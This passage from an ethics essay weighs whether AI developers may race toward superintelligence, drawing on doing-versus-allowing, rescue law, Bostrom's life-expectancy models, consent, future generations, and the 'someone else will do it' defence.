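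A moratorium can also be too broad. An officer who closed every road in the city because one street was crowded could not justify the delay to patients in ambulances on the other streets. A government that banned narrow medical AI along with general AI would likewise block rescues that endangered nobody, and to the patients it would be little better than the gunman. Fortune doubted that anyone was seriously calling for AI in science and medicine to slow down. That makes Andreessen's accusation less fair to his opponents, but a law can cover more than its supporters intend, because a general model that helps biologists may be the same one that worries regulators.

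The officer may also be mistaken, perhaps because the packed street on her screen was a recording from the day before. We would judge her by the evidence she had and by whether she could have checked it. A government that blocks a possible cure has a similar duty to find out whether the danger is real, and to let the work continue if it isn't. Otherwise patients will keep dying because of the block after the reason for it has gone.

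### Preventing a rescue in American law

American law generally treats blocking a rescue as worse than failing to attempt one, which counts against the critic's appeal to what people can sue for. Under the common law, most people have no duty to rescue a stranger, so a strong swimmer may usually watch a stranger drown without owing compensation. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law, has separate rules for people who get in a rescuer's way. Under section 326, someone who intentionally prevents a third person from giving necessary aid is liable for the physical harm that results. Section 327 extends liability to someone who negligently prevents the aid, if they know or have reason to know that the third person is giving it or is ready to give it.

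A California case, *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983), shows how little interference may be enough for liability. A man came into a bar, reported that somebody was threatening another man at a nearby saloon, and asked the bartender to call the police or let him use the telephone. The bartender refused both, and the threatened man was shot dead. The appeal court held that the bar's owner could be liable for the bartender's refusal to let the man call, even though the telephone belonged to the bar.

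Governments sometimes block rescues as well. In *Ross v. United States* (1990), a boy was drowning in Lake Michigan and several people were ready to search for him. A deputy sheriff ordered them to stay out of the water and threatened to arrest them, because county policy reserved such rescues for the sheriff's divers. The boy died, and a federal appeals court allowed his family's claim against the county to go ahead.

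The deputy fits Barnett's fear much better than the retired scientist does. He used the government's power to stop volunteers from saving someone, and he had no other rescue ready. But the volunteers endangered only themselves. If they had proposed to save the boy by opening a dam above a town, the deputy would have been right to stop them.

The case closest to a ban on uninvented cures is *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*. Abigail Burroughs, a 21-year-old student, died of cancer in 2001 after trying and failing to obtain experimental drugs. Her father founded a group that sued the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs companies may sell in the United States. The group argued that terminally ill patients with no approved treatment left had a constitutional right to buy drugs that had passed Phase I trials, the first small safety tests in people.

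In 2006, a panel of three judges in Washington ruled for the group by two votes to one, but the full court reversed the decision in 2007 by eight votes to two. The group had compared the FDA to someone who interferes with a rescue. The full court's majority replied that the rule about rescues covers necessary aid, and that nobody had yet shown the drugs to be safe, let alone effective.

That reply would count even more heavily against a patient who objected to an AI moratorium. Abigail Burroughs wanted particular drugs that already existed, whereas a patient today can't name the drug that a future AI system would discover. In her case, the danger also fell mainly on the patients asking for the drugs, so the FDA was protecting them from their own choices, which is usually harder to justify than protecting other people.

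However, the court decided only that the Constitution left the matter to elected politicians, not that the FDA was right to refuse or that nobody died as a result. In 2018, Congress passed the Right to Try Act, which lets patients with life-threatening diseases ask manufacturers for such drugs without the FDA's permission. The Act does not oblige manufacturers to agree, so it gives patients some protection from being blocked but no right to be helped. The Restatement makes the same distinction.

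### Whether governments can say they only allowed it

Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule think that governments should not rely on the difference between acts and omissions at all. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), they considered studies that appeared to show that each execution deters many murders, up to eighteen by one estimate. If those studies are right, they argued, a government that abolishes the death penalty is choosing a policy under which more innocent people die. It can't excuse itself by saying that private criminals commit the murders, because a government always chooses between sets of rules, and whatever it permits is part of the set it chose.

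The studies have not held up well. In 2012, a committee of the National Research Council concluded that research on deterrence had not established whether the death penalty raises, lowers or has no effect on the murder rate. But the argument about governments doesn't depend on the statistics, and it applies easily to AI. A government chooses more deaths from disease if it bans advanced AI and a higher risk of catastrophe if it permits it, so it can't claim to be uninvolved either way.

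Andreessen might welcome the first half of this, because a regulator could no longer say that cancer, not the moratorium, killed the patients. But he would also have to accept the second half, which makes a government that let companies race just as responsible if their AI killed everyone. With *w* and *e* both at 1, a one-year moratorium is worthwhile if it removes more than 0.76 points of risk. This threshold is ten times the one in the ambulance reply, and a tenth of what it would be if a moratorium counted as doing harm and a catastrophe as something the government merely allowed.

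Taken by itself, the argument seems to permit too much. Foot's judge is a government official, and he can save five hostages by framing and executing an innocent man. If governments can't appeal to the difference between what they do and what they allow, it is hard to see why he shouldn't, apart from the damage to public trust if people found out. Most people think a state that executes an innocent man has done something worse than a state that fails to prevent a murder.

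Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to keep some distinction of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he argues that holding oneself to moral requirements means taking charge of one's own conduct, which is something one does rather than merely allows. People who treat each other as responsible must therefore attach special importance to what they do. If they cared only about making the best use of every opportunity to affect the world, they would treat themselves and each other as instruments. Scheffler was writing about people, and one could reply that a government *is* an instrument, which citizens set up to get certain results. But citizens also blame governments and demand apologies from them, which would be an odd way to treat an instrument.

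A more limited version of Sunstein and Vermeule's point survives this objection. Governments can merely allow things, but they often say they are allowing something when they are doing more. A government that subsidises data centres, buys AI systems for its army and presses companies to stay ahead of a foreign rival has taken part in the race. If a catastrophe followed, it could not say that private companies had done all the harm. If the catastrophe were given the full weight of 10, a one-year moratorium would have to remove only 0.76 points of risk instead of 7.6, even if the moratorium counted as doing harm to patients.

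## Whether shared benefit or consent justifies the risk

The patient whom Foot's hospital kills does not benefit from the gas. A developer who races has a defence that the hospital lacks, because nearly everyone the AI endangers might also benefit from its cures. People often accept danger for their own good, as when they have surgery. If racing is like that, premise 4 is false, and a developer could accept the rest of the argument and still race.

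### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares humanity's choice about building superintelligence to that of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is considering a bypass. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing daily risk of a fatal heart attack. The patient may die on the operating table, but a successful operation would bring many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which opponents of racing to build superintelligence sometimes use, because people who refuse to build it will still die of something.

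The comparison works only if "humanity" means the people now alive. They will all die, but humanity can continue because new people are born. Bostrom openly adopts what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of existing people, and leaves future generations to later work.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine would lower everyone's annual chance of dying to about 0.07%, the rate among healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, and keep it there. Someone with that chance of dying each year can expect to live for 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, more years. If launching has a probability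 *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence only extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if each year of life also became twice as good. On his own website, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the text he posted on an online forum, he writes only that this becomes "plausible", which is the better wording because the inputs are so uncertain.

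### How long to wait

A heart patient can also postpone the operation in the hope of a safer one, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom models this choice by assuming that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting another year makes sense roughly as long as it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by more than people's chance of dying of something else that year. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of it every year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is a little over nine years. In both cases, people should launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

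He then makes the patient more realistic. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails, so one of the later models gives less weight to each extra year as life gets longer. It also discounts the future by 3% a year and assumes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good. Together, these changes lengthen the wait from eight months to about thirteen, and people still launch at a risk of about 18%.

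In another version, safety research speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. The best plan is then usually to reach that point quickly and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the wait, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. A medical breakthrough that lowered death rates without superintelligence would lengthen the wait.

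Bostrom's timing models represent 40 years of remaining life as a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, a simplification that may matter more than any of these refinements. Among 8.2 billion people, that would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million implied by his own daily figure. Most people with 40 years left are very unlikely to die this year and much more likely to die decades from now, so the models exaggerate how many people would miss the cures because of a short delay. The table gives the risk at which launching becomes the better choice in his basic timing model, first with his death rate and then with the real one.

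| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Risk at launch if 2.5% of people die each year | Risk at launch if 0.76% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 39% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

If we use the real death rate, people facing a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year should wait roughly ten years rather than eight months, even after accounting for the ageing of today's population.

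Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any policy. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, for example by pushing development into less scrupulous countries. One commenter complained that he treats death as the worst outcome, when a system that obeyed only a few powerful people might keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. The models also do not address who has the right to decide.

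### The patient's permission

Benefit to the patient is only part of what makes surgery permissible. A surgeon who thinks an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's agreement. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would almost certainly save her, and a surgeon who gives it to her anyway wrongs her, even if it works. Quinn would say that her body is hers, so her refusal carries some weight even when it is bad for her.

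A commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that the analysis ignores the patient's own preferences and leaves the decision to "a utilitarian social planner". Others in the discussion credit this objection to the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit. Bostrom replied that the patient "presumably gets to make the final decision", but that someone else can still analyse the tradeoffs to inform it. He said one can likewise study how different choices about AI would affect people, regardless of who ought to make those choices. He added that the actual decision will probably come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

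That is a fair defence of the paper, since a doctor can tell you the odds of an operation without performing it. It doesn't help a developer, who would be imposing the risk.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström thinks that the paper's silence about consent suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset". He expects that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would rudely dismiss the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He cites no survey, and people might answer differently if they were dying or had thought about it for longer. But he thinks it is a kind of paternalism to override their answer on the grounds that they must be confused about what they want. He accepts some paternalism, but not imposing a 95% chance of killing everyone in order to give people longer lives.

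Surgeons sometimes operate on an unconscious, bleeding patient without asking, because they assume he would agree. A developer could similarly say that everyone would agree to be cured of ageing if they understood the offer. But surgeons rely on this assumption only when they can't ask, and most people are able to answer. In Häggström's example, even the taxi driver asks his passengers before trying to jump the bridge.

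The harder problem is that developing superintelligence exposes everyone to the risk, including those who refuse it. In a hospital, one patient can choose a risky bypass without endangering the patient in the next bed. But honoring a refusal of superintelligence would keep a dying patient from a cure that she would gladly risk her life for. On Quinn's view, those exposed against their will have the stronger complaint, because the dying patient can accept the risk only for herself.

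### Vetoes and majorities

If each person's consent covers only that person, racing would seem to need everyone's consent. Hansson's argument about vetoes implies that this rule would forbid most large projects, even building a road. But Häggström reports that Hansson also thinks anything less than unanimous consent should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

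Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent does not suit large engineering projects. He thinks the closest comparison to superintelligence may be geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, because it too could affect nearly everyone. He asks instead for democratic consent, which would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understand it. In 2025, he wrote that we had none of this. In his later essay, he proposes that developers should have the consent of at least "a solid majority of the world's population". He suggests that requiring literally everyone's consent would go a bit too far, because it would amount to a blanket prohibition.

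However, a majority vote differs in kind from consent. In Foot's hospital, five of the six patients would presumably vote for the gas, and the sixth would have the same complaint after the vote as before. If two-thirds of humanity voted to accept a 10% risk of extinction, about 2.7 billion people would be on the losing side, and the gamble would kill 270 million of them on average. The roughly two billion people under 15 would presumably have no vote.

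We let majorities impose some deadly risks on people who object. A democracy at war may conscript citizens who voted against the government, and many people accept this if the enemy is dangerous enough and volunteers are too few. A vote to race would have to meet a similar standard. Opponents would be right to ask whether ageing is an emergency of the same kind, and why the race can't wait until the risk is lower. A country can conscript only its own citizens, so even a landslide vote in the United States would give an American developer no authority to impose the risk on people in Nigeria.

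A global vote would still answer the complaint that a few companies have unchecked power over everyone else's survival, and it would force developers to explain the danger to people who could say no. These are good reasons to treat majority support as necessary, as Häggström does, but they do not show that it would be sufficient.

### Two ambulances

Towns buy ambulances without asking every resident, although ambulances sometimes kill pedestrians. One explanation is that an ambulance makes each resident safer overall, so nobody has a reason to object in advance. If racing also lowered everyone's risk of death, a developer might not need anyone's permission.

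Kamm's ambulance cases test this idea. In one, a town's ambulance will save many patients but occasionally hit a pedestrian because the driver can't stop in time. In another, the ambulance will save even more patients because it won't stop for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to more deaths than it prevented. As long as nobody knows who will be a patient or a pedestrian, every resident has the best chance of survival with the second ambulance. MacAskill and Mogensen's computer-driven ambulance works like the second one, and they reject it. So lowering everyone's risk in advance seems to justify a policy that kills people by accident, but not one that requires running over someone the driver could have spared.

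Racing looks more like the ordinary ambulance, since no developer plans to let its AI kill anyone. But a developer would be like the ambulance that doesn't stop if it found clear signs that its system was about to kill people and left it running because it still expected the policy as a whole to save more people than it killed.

The ordinary ambulance is a better model for Bostrom's argument than the surgeon, because it doesn't require individual consent. But it justifies racing only if racing makes each person safer, not just people on average. The average person has a 0.76% chance of dying in the next twelve months, while a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has a chance of about 0.07%. If racing brings the cures a year closer but adds half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, the average person becomes more likely to live to see them, but the 20-year-old becomes less likely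 to. She is then in much the same position as Foot's sixth patient, except that she may later benefit from the cures herself.

A person might accept a slightly higher chance of dying this decade in return for a chance of living for centuries, depending on whether they expected to share in the benefit. A commenter on Bostrom's paper asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got to live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. Ambulances are easy to justify partly because they come for whoever calls, and a developer relying on the comparison with ambulances would have to promise similar access to the cures.

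### The argument from footnote 21

In a footnote, Bostrom says that his probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies when superintelligence launches. Another commenter thought this undermined much of the paper. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is exactly as good as the certainty that 97% of people die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live longer. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer that outcome to the gamble, because the survivors could have children. So if killing 97% of humanity for this purpose is horrible, the gamble must be horrible too.

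Bostrom answered that it would be highly misleading to say he had shown a 97% risk to be acceptable, because the model shows only that life expectancy would rise and leaves out a lot that matters. The commenter replied that the argument works equally well against the later models, with a smaller percentage. If the risk starts at 50% and safety research removes a twentieth of it each year, people in the basic timing model launch when the risk has fallen to 32%. The matching deal would be to kill 32% of humanity, or 2.6 billion people.

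Bostrom also answered that even if the two deals had the same expected results, there may be reasons to regard killing a random part of the population differently from "allowing technological progress to continue". This is a version of the doctrine of doing and allowing, and it is an odd argument for him to use because the doctrine usually supports the duty not to impose risk. It may help defend a government that leaves private companies alone, but it can't defend the companies, because a developer that builds a superintelligence does not merely allow it to exist.

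A better reply is that the commenter's method would prohibit too much. A town may run an ambulance that it expects to kill one pedestrian every ten years, but it may not choose a resident every ten years and shoot him. The expected deaths are the same, so the horror of the second policy can't be evidence against the first. Tenenbaum's distinction between killing and endangering would explain the difference. The commenter has shown that life expectancy is a poor guide to what we may do to people, but hasn't shown that every gamble with the same numbers as a massacre is equally bad.

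Consent also affects how we judge the same number of deaths. Suppose that all 8.2 billion people separately chose an operation that killed one patient in a hundred and cured the rest. About 82 million people would die, but this would be no more of an atrocity than deaths in ordinary surgery. If a government killed 82 million people by lottery to cure everyone else, it would be the worst crime in history. The surgical patients accepted the risk and could have refused it, but the lottery's victims had no such choice, and neither would people who died in an AI catastrophe.

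### People nobody can ask

Some of those people would be too young to consent. Parents can consent to surgery for a child only if it is in the child's interest. They could accept a 10% risk of death from surgery for a five-year-old with a fatal heart defect. But even with the parents' consent, no decent surgeon would take that risk with a healthy five-year-old to prevent a disease she would otherwise get at seventy. She could have the operation later, when surgeons had made it safer.

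People who do not exist yet also cannot consent. If someone hides a bomb under a primary school with a timer set for fifteen years, none of the children it kills are alive when he sets it, but he still murders them. A negative duty can therefore protect people who come into existence later. A developer that releases a system this year has a duty not to kill anyone through it in 2045, including children who are ten years old by then. It also has a duty not to leave future people living under the permanent control of a hostile AI.

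These future people raise what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Whether developers race or wait would affect which people are born, whereas the bomb doesn't affect which children go to the school. The choice would change where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, and within a few generations almost the whole population would be different people. Suppose racing leads to a world in which AI has taken control and people live poor, restricted lives that are still worth living. A woman born into that world in 2100 can't say that racing made her worse off, because she would never have existed if the developers had waited.

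One response is that a person can wrong someone without making them worse off overall. Gregory Kavka gives the example of a couple who accept money to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child has a life worth living and would not otherwise have existed, but it seems absurd to say that the couple have not wronged the child. If they violate the child's rights, a developer could also violate the rights of the woman in 2100. (If an AI made her life so bad that it was not worth living, she could make the ordinary complaint that she had been harmed.) Another response is that racing is wrong because it leads to a worse world, even if it is worse for nobody in particular, but this response no longer appeals to a duty not to harm people.

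The problem applies equally to delay, so it doesn't favour racing. A man who dies of cancer in 2100 because a moratorium delayed the cure can't say that the moratorium made him worse off either, since without it other people would have been born instead of him. People who are alive now or will be born very soon have the clearest complaints against either racing or delay.

### People who would never exist

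If humanity died out, an enormous number of possible people would never exist. They differ from the woman in 2100, who exists and can suffer. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates *going extinct*, the process in which people die, from *being extinct*, the state that follows. According to what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in going extinct. According to further-loss views, the absence of later generations is also bad.

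The two kinds of view differ most sharply over a peaceful extinction. If everyone freely decided not to have children, an equivalence theorist would see nothing wrong with humanity dying out. Henry Sidgwick, a classical utilitarian, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". The views also differ over how much worse it would be to kill all of humanity than to kill 99% of it. To an equivalence theorist, the difference is about 82 million more deaths. Parfit thought that those deaths mattered far more than all the others, because they would prevent everything humanity might still have achieved.

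Torres holds an equivalence view and quotes Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who reaches a similar conclusion from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which says an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People who never exist can't reject anything, so Finneron-Burns concludes that extinction would not be wrong if the principle permitting it had "no involuntary negative impacts on current people's interests". An AI that killed everyone would fail this test because it would harm the people it killed.

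The case against racing rests on a duty not to harm people. Extinction would wrong the eight billion people it killed, but people who are never conceived are not victims. Any duty to bring possible people into existence would look more like a positive duty to benefit them, or a duty to improve the world that we owe to no one. So an opponent of racing who gives extra weight to harm that people cause can't apply that weight to trillions of possible lives. The footnote argument also loses some of its force on an equivalence view, because if nobody alive cares what happens after their death, it makes no difference that 3% of humanity could have descendants.

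Many living people do care about humanity's future. One commenter was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. Another replied that falling birth rates and people's spending suggest they care much less about the distant future than about their own families. Both could be right, because people may care about the distant future but not enough to put it ahead of curing a parent's cancer.

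Barnett (MatthewJBar on Twitter) justifies accelerating AI largely by its benefits to the billions of people alive today. He says that almost nobody outside debates about AI asks him why he ignores the next billions of years. Commenting on Bostrom's paper, he objected that if each potential person has significant moral weight, more than 10²³ of them "will always swamp anything on the other side of the equation". He called a morality that treats the living as a rounding error "ghastly", and said he would reject it even if he thought AI was more dangerous.

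The arithmetic supports him. If all 10²³ possible people counted as much as we do, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in ten trillion would be worth more than the lives of everyone now on Earth, and would justify almost any delay, however many patients died. But this is an objection only to the argument for delay that counts possible people. The four-premise argument doesn't need to count them, because it can rest on the claim that a developer may not gamble with the lives of the eight billion people now alive.

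One can also give possible people some weight without adding them up one by one. Another commenter reworked Bostrom's basic timing model for people who would sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait about eleven years to launch instead of eight months. This would lower the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%, and they could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

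## Two defences of racing: the cures need it, and others would do it anyway

A developer that can't justify the risk by consent or a shared benefit may still argue that racing is necessary to get the cures, or that holding back is pointless because a rival would build the same AI anyway.

### Whether the cures could come more safely

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They want a global ban on superintelligence for now, though they hope humanity will build it eventually. Meanwhile, they recommend narrow medical AI and ordinary research, such as gene therapy and cancer vaccines. They also suggest preserving the brains of people who die until medicine can revive them. They think sick people would have a better chance of survival this way than if superintelligence were built now, and add that nobody has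 asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

Bostrom expects less from the alternatives. He thinks curing ageing will probably require superintelligence, and clinical trials would slow any medical gains that came before it.

The claim about sick people's chances depends more on the danger of AI than on the promise of gene therapy. A treatment still in the laboratory will probably come too late for a woman with a year to live. If superintelligence could arrive within months and had a 10% chance of killing her, it would give her a better chance than the treatment, but at Yudkowsky's estimate of over 95% it might not. Brain preservation could save her only if somebody later learned to revive her, which nobody can do now. Yudkowsky expects that an AI capable of making people immortal could also revive her, so preservation is a way to wait for superintelligence.

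Safer research can weaken the case for racing even if it doesn't cure ageing. The earlier limit of 0.76 percentage points of added risk, for a ten-year delay with *w* at 10, applies if patients get nothing while they wait. If safer research prevented half of the deaths from waiting, the limit would fall to 0.38 points, and if it prevented nine-tenths, to 0.076. The conflict between the two duties disappears only if safer research does as much for patients as racing would.

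### A drug from narrow medical AI

The most advanced test of narrow medical AI is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease gradually scars the lungs, and no existing treatment reverses it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management* describes the two specialised tools that Insilico Medicine used to find the drug. PandaOmics searches biological data for something in the body that a drug could target, and Chemistry42 designs molecules to act on it. For rentosertib, the target was TNIK, an enzyme involved in scarring. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, report that getting from the search for a target to a drug candidate took about 18 months.

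In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three doses of the inhibitor for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 ml at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group.

The result is encouraging but weak. The 95% confidence intervals were 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. A rough calculation from these figures puts the true difference between the groups between slightly below zero and about 250 ml, so the observed difference could be due to chance. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on the placebo,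 and that the findings on quality of life were largely inconclusive. Xu and colleagues report that few serious events were related to the treatment, and that those were about as common in every group.

In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the kind of large study that usually comes before approval. The trial will follow 320 patients at 47 centres in China for 52 weeks, according to a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026).

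Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that rentosertib reached Phase 3 without a superintelligence. But Bostrom is clearly right that trials are slow. Even if the software had found the drug in an afternoon, patients would get it only about 18 months sooner. AJMC also reports that drugs discovered with AI have failed in Phase 2 about as often as others. Testing a drug in people accounts for most of the time and uncertainty in developing it.

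A drug designed by superintelligence would have to go through the same trials, unless superintelligence could predict the results so well that regulators agreed to shorten or skip them. Bostrom's point about trials therefore supports racing only if superintelligence would remove this bottleneck. It might, but rentosertib is not evidence that it would.

### What general models add

General AI models have also contributed to medical research. In *Towards an AI co-scientist*, Gottweis and colleagues (2025) used a system based on Google's general model Gemini to suggest existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Some of the drugs inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Also in 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that Robin, its group of AI agents running on general language models, had proposed the glaucoma drug ripasudil as a treatment for a common cause of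 blindness. The drugs still needed testing in patients with those diseases.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease just a few years before there was a cure for it.

The models behind these laboratory results are already out of date, which suggests another alternative to racing. Companies could stop making their models more capable and let scientists keep using the current ones. Patients would then lose only what stronger models would have added. Stopping at a level of capability may also be easier than banning everything except narrow medical AI, because narrow tools use some of the same techniques as general models. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* explains that PandaOmics, for example, relies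 partly on pretrained transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots.

Researchers could test whether a cure depends on frontier AI by using specialised tools, an older general model and the newest one to design drugs for the same disease. Each would get the same laboratory budget, and the researchers would follow the resulting drugs through trials. If drugs from the newest model succeeded far more often, that would be good evidence that capability matters. A model that reliably predicted trial results before anyone ran the trials would be even better evidence. Faster drug design would not be good evidence, because it saves only months.

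Nobody can run this test on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, so Bostrom's claim about ageing remains a forecast. It would be more credible if success rates rose with each generation of models. Even then, Foot would not accept necessity as a sufficient defence, since making the hospital gas "inevitably" releases the fumes and she still forbids making it.

### If I don't, someone else will

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if nobody did this work, but thinks somebody else will do it if he refuses. Glover accepts that such reasoning can be right about the direct results, but points out that it often ignores indirect ones, since a refusal may encourage others to refuse.

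Glover also rejects a related excuse, that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits come upon a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no villager would notice the difference any one bandit makes, but all the villagers go hungry. Glover thinks each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager. An AI engineer who does a tiny part of the work on a dangerous system could hardly say that her part doesn't count. But this doesn't answer Glover's scientist, who thinks the total harm would be the same if he refused.

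In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit answers that an act which makes no difference by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but together they killed him. Parfit picks out the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. If five companies are racing and any one of them would build a dangerous AI even if the other four stopped, this group contains all five. It does not contain a university that trains only small models, because the university's stopping would not help prevent the harm.

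This explains why the five companies can't all excuse themselves by pointing to each other. It is less clear what one company should do if it is certain the other four won't stop.

Under the doctrine of doing and allowing, a person who does harm is still doing it rather than allowing it, even if someone else would have done it otherwise. If an assassin shoots a man whom a second assassin would have shot a minute later, the first assassin killed him. Foot would say that the first assassin started the fatal sequence, and Quinn would say that his most direct contribution to the death was an action. It may still matter that the victim had only a minute left, as it matters to Foot that the fat man in the flooding cave will drown anyway. But the fat man's companions blow him up to save their own lives, while the assassin kills only for money.

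A replaceable AI developer has the same problem. If a rival would release the same system on the same day, the developer adds nothing to the risk, but it also adds nothing to the cures, because the rival's AI would find them. So a developer can't claim both that patients depend on it and that its rivals would do the same work. If the second claim is true, its racing saves nobody, which leaves reasons like profit and prestige.

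A developer that stopped might slow the whole field a little. If that delayed AI by a month, at most about five million people would die whom AI might have saved, and everyone else would gain a month of safety research. At *w* = 1, the delay is worthwhile if that month lowers the risk by more than 0.063 percentage points, a twelfth of the figure for a year. Partial replaceability reduces both the harm and the benefit of stopping, so the balance between them stays about the same.

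### The careful developer

A developer has a better defence if whoever replaced it would be worse. Bernard Williams (1973), in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, imagines an unemployed chemist called George who hates chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that makes them. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams thinks this ignores George's special responsibility for what he does himself.

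Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends Anthropic with a more ambitious version of the argument. He thinks a careful company can make the whole industry safer by publishing its safety methods and by showing rivals that responsible practices attract staff and customers. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice persuaded them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He concludes that Anthropic can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

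Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in 2025 to help design the character of its models, gave a more uneasy defence in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He thinks AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. But he expected his work at Anthropic to do more good than harm. His position is coherent, since someone can think an industry should not exist in its present form and still try to make it less dangerous.

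The doctrine of doing and allowing usually forbids harming some people to stop others from doing greater harm. Foot's judge, for example, may not execute an innocent man even to stop rioters from killing five hostages. A careful developer seems to be in a similar position, because it risks killing people itself to make its rivals less likely to do so.

The developer can reply that the judge's victim was safe until the judge chose him, whereas nobody is safe from the rivals' AI. If the developer lowers the total risk, it lowers the risk to each person. This defence is stronger than the appeal to cures, because racing for cures could make a healthy 20-year-old less safe for the sake of older people, while lowering the risk of extinction makes both young and old safer.

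The defence depends on the total really falling. The figures below are invented, and assume that the two risks are independent.

| What the careful developer does | Risk from its own AI | Risk from rivals' AI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Joins and makes rivals much safer | 3% | 5% | 7.9% |
| Joins and makes rivals slightly safer, partly because it also speeds them up | 3% | 8% | 10.8% |

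If the developer adds a 3% risk of its own, it must cut its rivals' risk from 10% to about 7.2% just to keep the total at 10%. Amodei writes that a company has more power to make others improve if it leads, but acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". It is very hard to know which effect is larger, and a company that expects to profit from joining is badly placed to judge.

Even if the total falls to 7.9%, someone could object that the careful developer might kill people who would otherwise have lived. When its own AI causes a catastrophe, there is a 90% chance that the rivals' AI would not have done so, which means most of its victims would have survived. In Williams's other famous example, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but offers to free nineteen of them if a visitor called Jim shoots one. That case is easier in this respect because Jim's victim would certainly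 have died anyway.

Counting harm done ten times as much as harm allowed seems wrong when a policy makes each person safer. The developer's own 3% would then weigh as much as 30 points of risk from others, far more than the five points the developer removes. But a policy that makes everyone safer, like a vaccine that improves a child's own chances, doesn't put anyone's body at the disposal of others, which is what Quinn objected to. So the careful developer's reply seems to succeed if its estimates are right, although a parent has an authority over the child that no company has over the public.

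### Principles for a company that races

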